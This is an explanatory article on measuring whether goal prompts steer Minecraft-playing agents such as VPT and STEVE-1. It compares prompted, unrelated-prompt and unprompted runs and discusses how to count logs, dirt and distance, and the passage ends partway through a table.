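# Measuring whether goal prompts steer game-playing agents

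## What does it mean to steer a game-playing agent with a goal prompt?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that plays a video game, usually by reading the picture on the screen and sending key presses and mouse movements. A goal-conditioned agent also takes a goal prompt, which is text, a video clip or a vector that specifies what it should do. For example, the same agent should look for a tree when the prompt is "chop a tree" and for grass when it is "collect seeds". Steerability is how much the agent's behaviour changes in the intended direction when someone changes the goal.

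Researchers often study this kind of steering in Minecraft. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated landscape, gathers materials and makes tools from them, and is free to do almost anything in any order. The basic unit of wood is the log, which a player gets by hitting a tree trunk for about three seconds. Code can count logs easily, so the number an agent collects is a convenient running example.

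### Policies, episodes and imitation

An agent's policy is the part that chooses its actions. At each moment *t*, the policy assigns a probability to every available action *a*, based on what the agent has observed so far: π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t</sub>). The program draws an action from those probabilities, the game advances one frame, and the process repeats. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to a fixed time limit. At 20 frames per second, a five-minute episode of Minecraft contains 6,000 choices.

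One way to get a policy is to train it to imitate people. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, using about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. These videos don't record the player's key presses and mouse movements, so the researchers first paid contractors to play while software recorded both. They trained a model on 1,962 hours of this data to infer the player's action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. They used that model to label the internet videos with actions, then trained a policy to give high probability to the labelled action at each frame, given only the frames up to that point.

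The resulting agent, VPT, was trained only to match the actions of the people in the videos, so it chops trees, makes planks, swims and hunts animals roughly as they do. It takes no goal. An agent that acts without a goal prompt is an unconditional agent, and what it does is its default behaviour.

### How a goal enters the network

A goal-conditioned policy also depends on a goal *g*, and is written π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t</sub>, *g*). Adding the goal can take only a very small change to the network. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent of the same name, built from VPT. One part of VPT turns each frame into a vector, and a second part predicts the next action from the sequence of vectors. STEVE-1 adds the goal between the two parts by replacing each frame's vector *x* with *x* + *Wz* + *b*, where *z* is a vector that represents the goal and training sets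 the values of *W* and *b*. A short video clip can supply *z* directly. For a written instruction, a small extra network converts the text into the kind of vector that a matching clip would produce.

Newer agents often start from a large model that already reads text and images, so the goal is part of the text input. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent built this way. A Gemini model receives recent frames and a prompt containing the current instruction, then outputs text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. Most of the agent's training data by volume came from human play.

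Recordings of play rarely come with goals attached. Hindsight relabelling takes goals from the recording itself, by treating a moment that the player later reached as the goal of the actions before it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hockey player who shoots wide of the net. The same shot would have been a good one if the net had stood further to the right, and a learner can use it as an example of that. The paper applies relabelling to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applies it to imitation, since any run is a successful demonstration of how to reach its own final state.

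To train STEVE-1, its developers picked moments at random intervals in each recording and used each one as the goal for all the frames since the previous one. If a chosen moment shows a player cutting a log, the network can learn to treat the walking and hitting that came before as a way to get that log. The procedure does not recover what the player wanted, since the player may have been heading to a cave and cut the log in passing. The network learns which actions tend to precede a clip like that one, so a goal prompt during play amounts to a request for actions that usually lead to a similar clip.

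### Why an agent can ignore its goal

A network with a goal input may ignore it. Imitation learning trains the network to predict what a human player does next, which it can often do from the screen alone. For example, a player halfway through cutting down a tree will keep cutting, whatever goal is given as input.

Baker and colleagues encountered this when they trained a version of VPT on video captions so that it would take written prompts. They gave the agent a crafting window, materials and an instruction to make a particular item, and found that the instruction had no significant effect on what the agent made. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and was asked for a wooden one, which is weaker, it often made the stone one anyway, as most human players would. *STEVE-1* reports the same tendency in its own policy, which even with a goal "often fails to follow its instruction"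 and reverts to its earlier behaviour. Its developers therefore added classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the model's outputs with and without the goal.

Information theory gives a ceiling on how much a goal can matter in a given body of training data. Write *I*(*g*; *a* | *o*) for the information that the goal carries about the action, over and above what the observation already reveals. Then

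*I*(*g*; *a* | *o*) ≤ *H*(*a* | *o*) and *I*(*g*; *a* | *o*) ≤ *H*(*g* | *o*).

The term *H*(*a* | *o*) is the uncertainty about the next action given what is on the screen. It is small in the crafting window because human players are predictable there. The term *H*(*g* | *o*) is the uncertainty about the goal given the same screen. It is small when each scene in the data appears with only one task.

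In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) study robots that follow written instructions when the goal is predictable from the scene. People usually collect robot data by repeating one task in one fixed scene, so a cabinet in view nearly always means "open the cabinet", and a network gains almost nothing from using the instruction. They trained a robot-control model with the instruction hidden, and it succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for a model that had the instruction. The 47.8% is therefore almost no evidence that the second model follows instructions. On another set of tasks, where the same scene could call for several different actions, the model without instructions succeeded only 9.8% of the time, while the model with them reached 97.4%. The network could use the instructions, but it needed data in which the scene alone did not determine the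 task.

In *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained Minecraft agents by imitation to collect logs and hunt sheep. In one set-up, both tasks took place on the same grassy plains. In the other, every sheep hunt began on a snowy plain, so the colour of the ground revealed the goal. The two landscapes have much the same terrain and the tasks were about equally hard in both, but performance was clearly worse when both tasks took place on the grassy plains and the agent had to rely on the goal. As part of a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose feeding the goal into several layers of the network instead of joining it to the observation at a single point.

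### The quantity and the three comparisons

None of this settles whether a particular agent uses its goal, and for that one has to count something. A programmatic metric *m* is a number that code computes from the game's state or log, such as the logs collected in one episode. For a goal *g*, let M(*g*) be the mean of *m* over episodes under that goal, and let M(0) be the mean over episodes with no goal. The zero stands for the missing goal, not for a count of zero logs. With *n* episodes τ<sub>1</sub>, …, τ<sub>n</sub> under the goal, the estimate is

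M(*g*) ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *m*(τ<sub>i</sub>).

M(0) is included because an agent that has learned from human players will chop some wood without being prompted to. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes scores for how far a prompt can shift a chatbot's persona, and these scores also account for how the model behaves without steering.

The episodes in such an average normally differ in their environment seed, the number that fixes the game world and starting point. The SIMA Team mean environment seeds when they report 15 "random seeds" for each Minecraft task. A training seed fixes the randomness of one training run, so a new training seed gives a new agent. *Let's Play Again* (2019) refers to training seeds when it notes that researchers often train several agents with different random seeds.

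For example, the target goal could be "chop a tree", which is meant to raise the log count, and the unrelated goal could be "collect seeds".

Comparing M(chop) with M(0) tests whether the agent collects more logs with the prompt than without it. A steerable agent should at least do this, unless it already chops as fast as it can. But the gap is weak evidence of steering by itself, because the presence of any prompt may change behaviour. An agent that does little when its goal input is empty and becomes more active when given any text would also pass this test.

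Comparing M(chop) with M(seeds) accounts for the dawdler. Both sets of episodes have a prompt, and only the prompt's content differs, so a gap means that the content matters.

Comparing M(seeds) with M(0) tests whether an unrelated goal reduces the agent's default wood-chopping. If the log count under "collect seeds" stays at its default level, the agent may be collecting seeds, but it has not cut back on wood-chopping to do so.

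A line of arithmetic connects the three:

M(chop) − M(seeds) = [M(chop) − M(0)] + [M(0) − M(seeds)].

The count can therefore differ between the two goals because the target goal raises it, because the unrelated goal lowers it, or both. Four imaginary agents with invented log counts illustrate this.

| Agent | M(0) | M(chop) | M(seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chops wood | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Works harder under any prompt | 2 | 8 | 8 |
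| Chops by default, stops for other goals | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Chops mainly when told to | 4 | 10 | 1 |

The agent that works harder under any prompt quadruples its log count under "chop a tree", so reporting only that figure would make it look responsive. The agent that chops by default shows no gain over M(0), even though its prompt does control it, since "collect seeds" lowers its log count from 10 to 1. Real agents can come close to the second case. *STEVE-1* suggests that travelling far may have been an easy task for its agent because running around is close to what VPT does by default.

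### Steerability and competence

The agent that always chops wood is the simplest example of why steerability should be kept separate from competence, meaning how well an agent does a task. When the task is "chop a tree" and the score is the number of logs, this agent ties for the best score in the table. But all of its gaps are zero, because it chops wood whatever the prompt.

Less extreme versions of this agent occur in practice because tasks in these games share steps. Many tasks, such as making a furnace, require a wooden pickaxe and some stone. Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can earn reward by learning such general routines without connecting them to the instruction. They count an episode as a success only if the agent does everything the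 instruction specifies and triggers no other achievement in the game. An agent that does a bit of everything fails under this rule, but one that only ever collects wood would still succeed when the instruction happens to be "collect wood", so the rule depends on a good spread of instructions.

The wood-chopper does very well under another meaning of "steerability". In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, a study of image generators and language models, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) split a user's disappointment into two parts. The producibility gap is the shortfall between the best conceivable output and the best output the model can produce. The steerability gap is the shortfall between the best output the model can produce and what the user actually gets. A model with only one possible output has no steerability gap, and they note that constraining a model in this way makes it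 perfectly steerable. By contrast, an agent with only one behaviour has no steerability when tested with M(*g*) and M(0).

An agent's lack of skill can also hide its steerability. Suppose an agent given the prompt "hunt a sheep" chases sheep for five minutes and never catches one. The count of sheep caught would be zero with or without the prompt, although the prompt changed nearly everything the agent did. In *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models*, Gao, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a humanoid robot that loses its balance when told to raise its right leg. They class this as a failure to generate the behaviour, whether or not the robot's model interpreted the instruction correctly. Yet their steering score multiplies a measure of generation quality by measures of how well the behaviour meets the request, so a clumsy model that responds to every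 instruction will still score low.

Success rates on instruction-following benchmarks also mix an agent's response to its prompt with its skill at the task. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports average success on OpenHA, a set of Minecraft tasks that covers movement and mining, use of menus, and combat. The averages are 3.5% for VPT, 5.0% for STEVE-1, 69.6% for Script2Play (the paper's own agent), and 82.7% for Gemini 4 Argon (a general-purpose commercial model). STEVE-1's 5.0% could mean that it hardly responds to its prompts, or that it responds but lacks the skill to finish. To tell which, one has to count what the agent does under one goal, under another, and under none.

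## How was steerability tested in Minecraft, and what was found?

Two experiments established this counting method in Minecraft. In 2022, OpenAI's VPT team ran an agent under seven prompts and compared the counts. In 2023, the STEVE-1 team did much the same with eleven goals and added runs without a prompt.

### Training VPT on what players say

People who post Minecraft videos often talk as they play, and sometimes they announce what they are about to do, such as chopping down trees to make an axe. Baker and colleagues hoped that an agent trained on this commentary along with the video would later respond to similar sentences as prompts. They took a version of VPT with 220 million parameters and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on the videos in their collection that had closed captions, about 17,000 hours in total. They cut these videos into 30-second chunks and paired every frame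 with all the captions in its chunk, plus the caption lines just before and after. A separate OpenAI model converted the text into a vector of 4,096 numbers, a small network processed the vector, and the agent added the result to its representation of each frame.

Captions are fairly loose goal labels because all 600 frames in a 30-second chunk have the same text. If a player mentions trees at the start of a chunk and is fighting a zombie by the end, the agent trains on hundreds of frames of combat with a label about trees.

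Baker and colleagues wrote seven prompts in the style of the commentary and ran 1,000 five-minute episodes with each. They used four programmatic metrics: the amounts of wheat seeds, oak logs and dirt the agent collected, and its greatest horizontal distance from its starting point.

| Prompt | What the agent did, compared with other prompts |
|---|---|
| "I'm going to explore" | Travelled farther |
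| "I'm going to find water" | Travelled farther, collected fewer logs |
| "I'm going to collect seeds" | Collected many more seeds, travelled farther, picked up slightly more dirt |
| "I'm going to chop wood" | Collected more oak logs and slightly more dirt |
| "I'm going to collect dirt" | Collected much more dirt |
| "I'm going to dig as far as possible" | Collected much more dirt |
| "I'm going to make a house" | Made no clear progress towards a house |

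The prompts worked for all four metrics. Some also changed metrics they did not mention, and Baker and colleagues offer mundane explanations for this. Seeds come from grass, which does not grow in every biome (Minecraft's term for a climate zone such as desert or forest), so an agent looking for seeds may have to walk to find them. An agent that aims at grass or a tree can easily miss and dig up the ground instead, which would account for the extra dirt. An agent in water has no trees to cut down.

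The team could not get the agent to gather flowers or hunt animals, although a player can do both in the first few minutes. People do these things less often than they chop wood or dig, and hunting is also much harder. The appendix gives no counts for either, and none of its seven prompts mentions them. After watching videos of the agent under the house prompt, the team were not convinced that it took more steps towards building a house than it did under other prompts. The crafting instructions had also failed, and the team judged the agent's steerability "still too weak to be practically useful".

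All seven conditions in this experiment have a prompt, so the plots compare prompts only with one another. In the notation from earlier, they give M(chop) − M(seeds) but not M(0). Comparing prompts rules out an agent that merely works harder under any prompt, but it cannot show whether "I'm going to chop wood" raised the log count above its default level or the other six prompts lowered it. The paper reports elsewhere what VPT collects without a prompt, but those episodes last 60 minutes and those models had no caption training, so one cannot simply subtract those counts from the ones here.

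### How STEVE-1 gets its goals

STEVE-1's developers, at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, replaced the captions with more precise goal labels. They used MineCLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. One part of MineCLIP turns 16 consecutive frames, or 0.8 seconds of play, into a vector called an embedding, and another part turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. MineCLIP was trained to place the two embeddings close together when the clip and the sentence match.

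Hindsight relabelling was practical here because MineCLIP can embed any clip, so any moment in any recording can serve as a goal without a person describing it. The developers assembled 54 million frames, about a month of continuous play, and gave each stretch of 15 to 200 frames the embedding of its final moment as a goal. The player therefore always reached the goal within ten seconds, whereas a caption may have little to do with what the player does over the next half-minute.

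About 39 million of the frames came from paid players whom OpenAI had asked to build houses or obtain a diamond pickaxe. The other 15 million came from VPT agents. According to *STEVE-1*, the developers switched at random between VPT agents mid-episode and occasionally turned the agent to face another way. They expected these examples of abrupt changes in direction to make the trained agent easier to steer.

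The paper's prior, a small network that converts written prompts into embeddings, needed examples of sentences with matching clips. The developers labelled 2,000 clips by hand, less than half an hour of play in total. They then had GPT-3.5 write 8,000 more instructions and used MineCLIP to find the five closest clips for each of the 10,000 sentences.

Many of the clips MineCLIP picked showed a player hitting a block without breaking it. When prompted with such a clip, the agent avoided breaking blocks. The developers fixed the problem by shifting each clip eight frames (0.4 seconds) later. This shift matters a great deal because the agent is scored on the number of blocks it collects.

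Two further experiments tested how much of STEVE-1's ability came from its own training and how much from the models it was built on. In one, the developers removed every sentence containing "dirt" or "dig" from the prior's training data, about 10% of the total, and retrained the prior. The agent could still dig holes and collect dirt on request, though its performance dropped slightly on all tasks. MineCLIP probably already connected those words with the right kind of video, so the prior had less to learn. In the other experiment, they trained a version of STEVE-1 from random weights instead of starting from VPT. It collected dirt fairly well but, unlike versions that started from VPT, could not find and chop down trees. The developers take this as evidence that most of STEVE-1's abilities come from VPT. Fine-tuning required only about 1% more computation and mainly made VPT's existing skills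 available on request.

### The test with an unconditional agent

The "Steerability with Programmatic Metrics" section in the appendix to *STEVE-1* follows the plots by Baker and colleagues and uses the same four kinds of metric: seeds, logs, dirt and distance. There are eleven goals: dig, get dirt, look at the sky, break leaves, chop a tree, collect seeds, break a flower, explore, swim, go underwater and open the inventory, which is the screen that lists what the player is carrying. Each goal has a text version and a visual version. For the visual version, the developers picked a 16-frame clip of a player carrying out the goal. They also tried longer text prompts for dirt, wood and seeds.

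They ran each prompt for ten episodes of 3,000 frames (2.5 minutes), using the same ten environment seeds for every prompt. This keeps the comparison fair, because a world where the agent starts near few trees affects all the prompts. They also used the same runs for more than one measurement. For example, the "chop a tree" episodes supply the target result for collecting logs and an unrelated-goal result for collecting seeds.

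To measure the default level, M(0), the developers ran 110 episodes of a VPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on videos of the early game. This is a separate network from STEVE-1, so M(0) here was measured on a closely related model rather than on the agent itself.

The researchers counted items by recording the largest number in the agent's inventory at any moment of the episode. If an agent gathers ten logs, turns six into planks and then gathers two more, it has collected twelve logs but scores ten. The score is therefore a lower bound on the number of items collected, and it is furthest below the true count for agents that use up what they gather.

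### More of the target, less of other things

With the matching text prompt, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt as the unconditional agent, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood, and it travelled 4.3 times as far. It collected far more of an item when prompted for that item than when prompted for something unrelated.

The unrelated prompts had an effect of their own. *STEVE-1* reports that under a prompt unrelated to an item, the agent pursued that item less than the unconditional agent did. The paper's example is the log count under "break a flower". For logs, then, the order is

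M(chop) > M(0) > M(flower),

so of the four imaginary agents described earlier, STEVE-1 most resembles the one that chops mainly when told to.

Dirt does not fit this order so neatly. The paper gives the amount collected under five text prompts, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Prompt | Mean dirt collected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
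| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| a long prompt: "get dirt" plus four similar phrases | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

The highest of these means is 26.7. If that is 75 times what the unconditional agent collected, the unconditional agent averaged about 0.36 blocks of dirt per episode, or less if the 75-fold increase was calculated from a lower mean. "Collect seeds" therefore seems to have raised dirt collection well above the default, perhaps because an agent swinging at grass often hits the ground. Even "break a flower" has a mean above 0.36, although its interval includes that value. Because the unconditional agent collects so little dirt, an unrelated prompt could hardly reduce the amount.

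The same arithmetic helps explain why the multiples differ so much. Dirt has a multiple of 75 largely because VPT collects hardly any by default, whereas it chops a fair number of trees unprompted. The difference in multiples therefore doesn't mean that STEVE-1 is fifteen times as steerable towards dirt as towards wood.

The results also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. The agent collected almost three times as much dirt with the long prompt as with "get dirt". If the headline multiple of 75 comes from the long prompt, "get dirt" would give a multiple of only about 26 for the same agent in the same ten worlds. The developers found that long prompts improved results for wood and seeds as well. They wrote these prompts by stringing together many terms related to the task, a technique borrowed from people who write prompts for image generators.

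Clips often worked better than text. The developers suggest that the prior may lose some of a sentence's meaning, and that a clip demonstrates the task more precisely than a few words. A weak result with a text prompt could therefore come from the prior, even if the policy would respond well to the right vector.

### Eleven prompts against eleven behaviours

Some of the eleven goals, such as looking at the sky, have no obvious item to count, so the developers used MineCLIP to measure how close each episode ever came to the goal's embedding. With visual prompts, the closest match for nine of the eleven goals came from the episodes prompted with that goal. But the agent's goal embeddings also come from MineCLIP, so any error in MineCLIP could affect both the agent's behaviour and its score. The developers therefore watched the same videos and judged which of the eleven behaviours occurred under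 each prompt.

*STEVE-1* includes the full 11-by-11 matrix of success rates. The table below condenses it and gives the rates as episodes out of ten.

| Behaviour | Episodes with its own prompt | Most episodes with any other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dig | 10 | 10 (dirt, seeds) |
| Get dirt | 10 | 9 (dig, seeds) |
| Look at the sky | 10 | 8 (leaves) |
| Break leaves | 7 | 9 (wood) |
| Break wood | 10 | 4 (leaves) |
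| Collect seeds | 5 | 3 (flower) |
| Break a flower | 2 | 1 (wood, seeds, swim) |
| Explore | 10 | 10 (swim) |
| Swim | 8 | 9 (explore) |
| Go underwater | 4 | 5 (swim) |
| Open the inventory | 10 | 10 (sky) |

On average, a behaviour occurred in 78% of episodes that used the prompt for it and in 18% of episodes that used a different prompt. By this rough measure, the prompts had a large effect.

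In three exceptions, another prompt produced a behaviour more often than the matching prompt did. The agent broke leaves most often when told to break wood, swam most often when told to explore, and went underwater most often when told to swim. For swimming and going underwater, the difference was one episode each. Digging, exploring and opening the inventory were ties. The matching prompt led outright for the other five of the eleven behaviours, though for flowers the lead was only two episodes to one.

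Much of the overlap is expected, because an agent can follow its prompt perfectly and still score in several rows. For example, a tree's leaves block access to its trunk, and an agent that swims for two minutes also explores. But in all ten episodes with the "look at the sky" clip, the agent also opened its inventory, which is hard to explain as part of looking up.

The agent swam under eight of the ten other prompts, including in seven of ten episodes for "break a flower". The matrix has no column for an unconditional agent, so it can't show whether these prompts encouraged swimming or VPT often ends up in the water anyway.

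According to the paper's abstract, STEVE-1 robustly completes 12 of 13 tasks. The 13 include two longer tasks. This assessment seems generous, at least for visual prompts. Collecting flowers is the obvious failure, as it was for Baker and colleagues, but the agent also went underwater in only four of ten episodes and collected seeds in five.

### Changing the prompt halfway through

The two longer tasks were to build a tower and to make wooden planks. When the developers prompted STEVE-1 with either of these from the start, it almost never succeeded. They then gave it two prompts in succession. For the tower, they prompted it for the first 1,500 frames with a clip of a player getting dirt, and for the remaining 1,500 with a clip of a player building a tower. For the planks, the first prompt was to break wood. With these sequences, it built a tower 50% of the time and made planks 70% of the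 time.

These runs show steering within a single episode. In the tower task, the agent began collecting dirt at once, and its supply grew until the prompt changed. Then the agent's height rose rapidly and its dirt ran down as it built. Logs and planks followed the same pattern in the other task. A fixed habit of gathering first and building later is unlikely to explain these curves, because the agent switched just as the prompt changed. An agent with that habit should also have managed a tower or some planks when it had the building or crafting prompt from the start.

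### How the effect grew with training data

The developers also measured STEVE-1 at several points during training, from 20 million to 100 million frames. They used clips as prompts so that any weakness in the prior would not affect the results. For each of the four metrics, they plotted one curve for the relevant prompt and another for the irrelevant ones. For logs, the relevant prompt was the clip of a player breaking wood.

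The irrelevant curve helps distinguish better steerability from a general increase in activity. An agent that had only become faster and more active would collect more logs under every prompt, so both curves would rise together, whereas better steerability widens the gap between them.

The metrics responded differently to more training, though none got worse. According to *STEVE-1*, distance and seeds did not improve significantly after 20 million frames. For distance, this may be because VPT runs around by default. For seeds, the developers think more training might still help, since the agent's performance was well short of what is possible. Logs and dirt barely changed until 60 million frames, then began to improve rapidly.

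The result of a test at 40 million frames would therefore have depended on the metric. Someone who looked only at logs might have concluded the method did not work.

Success with two prompts in a row improved more steadily over training. The developers attribute this to the agent becoming reliable at different steps at different times, since a sequence succeeds only if every step does.

### Why the comparison with text-conditioned VPT is loose

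*STEVE-1* also compares its agent with the caption-trained version of VPT. With matching text prompts, STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times as much dirt, 4.4 times as much wood and 8.1 times as many seeds, and travelled 2.2 times as far. The developers did not run the older agent themselves. They took its results from Baker and colleagues and marked them with an asterisk in their plots, because the two experiments differ in several ways:

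- The older agent's episodes lasted five minutes, twice as long as STEVE-1's.
- STEVE-1's score is the maximum number of items in the inventory, which can miss items that the agent used or threw away.
- The older results average over 1,000 episodes per prompt, compared with ten for STEVE-1, so the STEVE-1 figures are far more exposed to luck.
- The older log count covers only oak, while the newer paper describes its count simply as logs.
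- The older agent had one plain sentence per goal, while STEVE-1 also had long prompts that its developers had designed to get more out of it.

Shorter episodes and a stricter count both put STEVE-1 at a disadvantage, so they cannot explain why it did better. The long prompts favoured STEVE-1, and the wider definition of a log may have too. STEVE-1 still very likely responds more strongly to prompts, but the exact multiples are not very reliable.

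These results allow a rough comparison that the 2022 experiment left out, between the caption-trained agent and unprompted VPT. STEVE-1 collected 4.9 times as much wood as unprompted VPT and 4.4 times as much as the caption-trained agent, so the caption-trained agent collected only about 1.1 times as much wood as unprompted VPT, despite having twice as long. By the same calculation, it travelled about 2 times as far and collected about 2.7 times as many seeds and 23 times as much dirt. So "I'm going to chop wood", which clearly beat the other six prompts, may not have raised wood-chopping above its default level. That default is a high baseline, because it comes from a VPT model fine-tuned on the early game, when players chop a lot of wood.

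### A rerun in friendlier surroundings

*MineDreamer* (2024) describes an agent that keeps STEVE-1's policy but changes where the goals come from. An image generator repeatedly draws what the next step of the task should look like, and the drawing helps form the goal. The paper reports a rerun of STEVE-1's programmatic test, again with ten environment seeds and 3,000 frames per episode, but with the agent placed in a biome that suited each task. The unconditional agent was a version of VPT that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning.

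MineDreamer collected 7 times as much wood as the unconditional agent and 1.4 times as much as STEVE-1. It follows that STEVE-1 collected about 5 times as much as the unconditional agent. The same calculation for the other metrics gives a partial check on the original results:

| Metric | STEVE-1 relative to unconditional VPT, original test | The same, implied by the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 | about 20 |
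| Seeds | 22 | about 38 |
| Wood | 4.9 | about 5 |
| Distance | 4.3 | about 2.3 |

STEVE-1 stayed well ahead of the unconditional agent on all four, and its multiple for wood was almost the same as in the original test. Its multiple for dirt fell from 75 to 20 because the unconditional agent collected a little over one more block per episode. *MineDreamer* gives its own agent's average under "Collect dirt" as 65.2 blocks, which implies about 31 for STEVE-1 and about 1.6 for the unconditional agent. STEVE-1's highest average with a text prompt in the original test was 26.7, so the lower multiple does not mean that it got worse at collecting dirt.

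The rerun also included a version of the agent with random noise in place of the drawings. Its average fell from 24.3 logs to 2.7 under "Chop a tree" and from 65.2 blocks to 10.9 under "Collect dirt", so the content of the drawings clearly matters. The noise did not remove the goal completely, because the network that prepares the goal vector also receives the written instruction. This may be why the agent still dug up more dirt than unprompted VPT.

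The main comparison in *MineDreamer* tests each metric only with its matching instruction, so it cannot show that unrelated goals lower a count. Later work has used these item counts to rank agents. *Optimus-2* (2025) reports gains of 5% for logs, 4% for seeds, 31% for dirt and 35% for stone over the best previous agent. An agent could make such gains by following its instructions more closely or by digging faster.

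## What should a programmatic metric count?

There are several ways to count even something as simple as logs, and they can give opposite answers about the same episodes.

### Logs gathered, held and left over

Suppose an agent gathers ten logs, uses six for crafting, and ends the episode with four. The most it held at once is ten if it gathered them all before crafting, and fewer if it crafted along the way.

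| What the agent does | Picked up | Most held at once | Held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers ten, then crafts with six | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Gathers six, crafts with all six, gathers four more | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Gathers five and keeps them | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Judged by what it holds at the end, the agent that gathered five logs beats two agents that gathered twice as many.

This matters for steering because a prompt may change how much an agent crafts as well as how much it gathers. For example, an agent might gather ten logs with or without the prompt "chop a tree", but use six of them for crafting when it has no prompt. The prompt only stops the crafting, so the pick-up count is ten both times. The final log count, however, rises from four to ten, which could be mistaken for strong steering towards wood.

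Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), who developed STEVE-1, counted the largest number of an item the agent held at once. Crafting can still distort this count, though less than it distorts the final inventory. Their unconditional agent was a VPT model fine-tuned on the early game, when players turn a lot of wood into planks. If that agent crafted between trees while STEVE-1 kept chopping, this count would miss more of the unconditional agent's logs and exaggerate STEVE-1's 4.9-fold gain in wood. Pick-up counts from the same episodes would show whether this happened.

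Counting pick-ups is usually the best way to measure gathering, although a log that the agent drops and picks up again is counted twice. The count also excludes logs that the agent cuts but doesn't pick up. That is right for "collect wood" but arguably wrong for "chop a tree", which is better measured by the number of log blocks broken.

Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *HISTEVE 1.0*, use a different rule to decide whether their Minecraft agent, HiSTEVE, has obtained an item during training. The agent must hold a set number more of the item than it started with. Breaking a block without collecting it does not count, nor does crafting an item but leaving it in the crafting window. Subtracting the starting amount is essential whenever the tester supplies materials, because an agent that starts with ten logs would otherwise score ten without collecting any.

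### Farthest point or path length

Distance has the same problem. Let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the agent's horizontal position at frame *t*. Its farthest distance from the start is the largest value of |*p*<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>|, and its path length is the sum of the lengths of its steps, Σ |*p*<sub>t+1</sub> − *p*<sub>t</sub>|. An agent that walks once around a square with sides of 50 blocks has a path length of 200 and a farthest distance of about 71. An agent that paces back and forth across a ten-block clearing can also have a path length of 200, but its farthest distance is at most ten.

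Both the VPT and STEVE-1 experiments used the farthest horizontal distance. This suits "go explore", because pacing around a tree does not raise it. It would be a poor metric for "explore a cave", because an agent can climb down a deep shaft without moving horizontally. Path length suits a prompt such as "keep moving".

### By-products

An agent can also raise a metric by accident, as agents prompted to collect seeds did with distance and dirt in the VPT experiment. "Collect seeds" is therefore a poor unrelated goal to compare against when the metric is distance or dirt. Comparing "go explore" only with "collect seeds" will underestimate how much the explore prompt increases the distance the agent travels. "Look at the sky" would be a fairer comparison because it gives the agent no reason to go anywhere.

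Recording every metric under every prompt makes side effects easier to recognise. For example, a rise in dirt under "collect seeds" would appear next to a much larger rise in seeds.

The metric should also be as specific as the prompt. Lifshitz and colleagues found that when they showed STEVE-1 a video of someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. This would be a success if the metric counted all animals hit, but a failure if it counted only cows. Both counts are worth recording, because together they show that the prompt moved the agent towards animals in general.

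### Tasks the agent cannot do, and tasks it does anyway

In a desert with no trees, even a perfectly steerable agent collects no logs with or without the prompt. Suppose a fraction *q* of the environment seeds start near trees, and the agent collects nothing in the rest. The average gap M(chop) − M(0) is then *q* times the gap in the seeds near trees. The ratio M(chop)/M(0) does not change, because *q* cancels, but it is estimated from fewer useful episodes.

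Many tasks need more than the right landscape. STEVE-1 can make a wooden pickaxe only if it has the materials and is already looking at a crafting table. It can hit a cow only if it is close to the cow and facing it. A score of zero on either task may mean only that the episode started in the wrong place.

In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this automatically for 3,452 short Minecraft tasks. GPT-4o, a language model, writes game commands that set the biome, the agent's inventory and the animals nearby. It then checks them for mistakes, such as providing only cows for a sheep hunt. The game runs the commands, and if they produce error messages, the model uses those to try again.

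However, a starting state that supplies everything a task needs can also reveal the task. One of Zheng and colleagues' examples of a sheep hunt puts a sword in the agent's inventory and a sheep a few blocks away, and a human player dropped into that scene might well attack the sheep without any instruction. On their 0-to-1 scale for sheep hunting, a VPT model that takes no instructions scored 0.55 and STEVE-1 scored 0.30. A steering test should therefore use the same starting states for every prompt and for the unconditional agent, ideally with trees, grass and animals all within reach, so that only the prompt distinguishes one task from another.

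Some tasks need no prompt because default play already does them. On exploring, the same VPT model scored 0.90 and STEVE-1 scored 0.95. No prompt could have improved on VPT's score by more than 0.10. Collecting dirt left more room for improvement, with VPT scoring 0.30 and STEVE-1 scoring 0.85. Across five navigation tasks, VPT was slightly ahead, averaging 0.75 against 0.73. When default play already scores near a metric's maximum, the metric is more useful for testing whether prompting a different goal lowers the score.

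### Counts, successes and times

After deciding what to count, the tester also has to choose how to turn each episode into a score. For example, an agent might collect 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 logs in five episodes without a prompt, and 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 in five episodes with the prompt "chop a tree".

| Score | No prompt | "Chop a tree" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of logs | 4 | 10 |
| Episodes with at least 1 log | 100% | 100% |
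| Episodes with at least 7 logs | 0% | 100% |
| Episodes with at least 15 logs | 0% | 0% |

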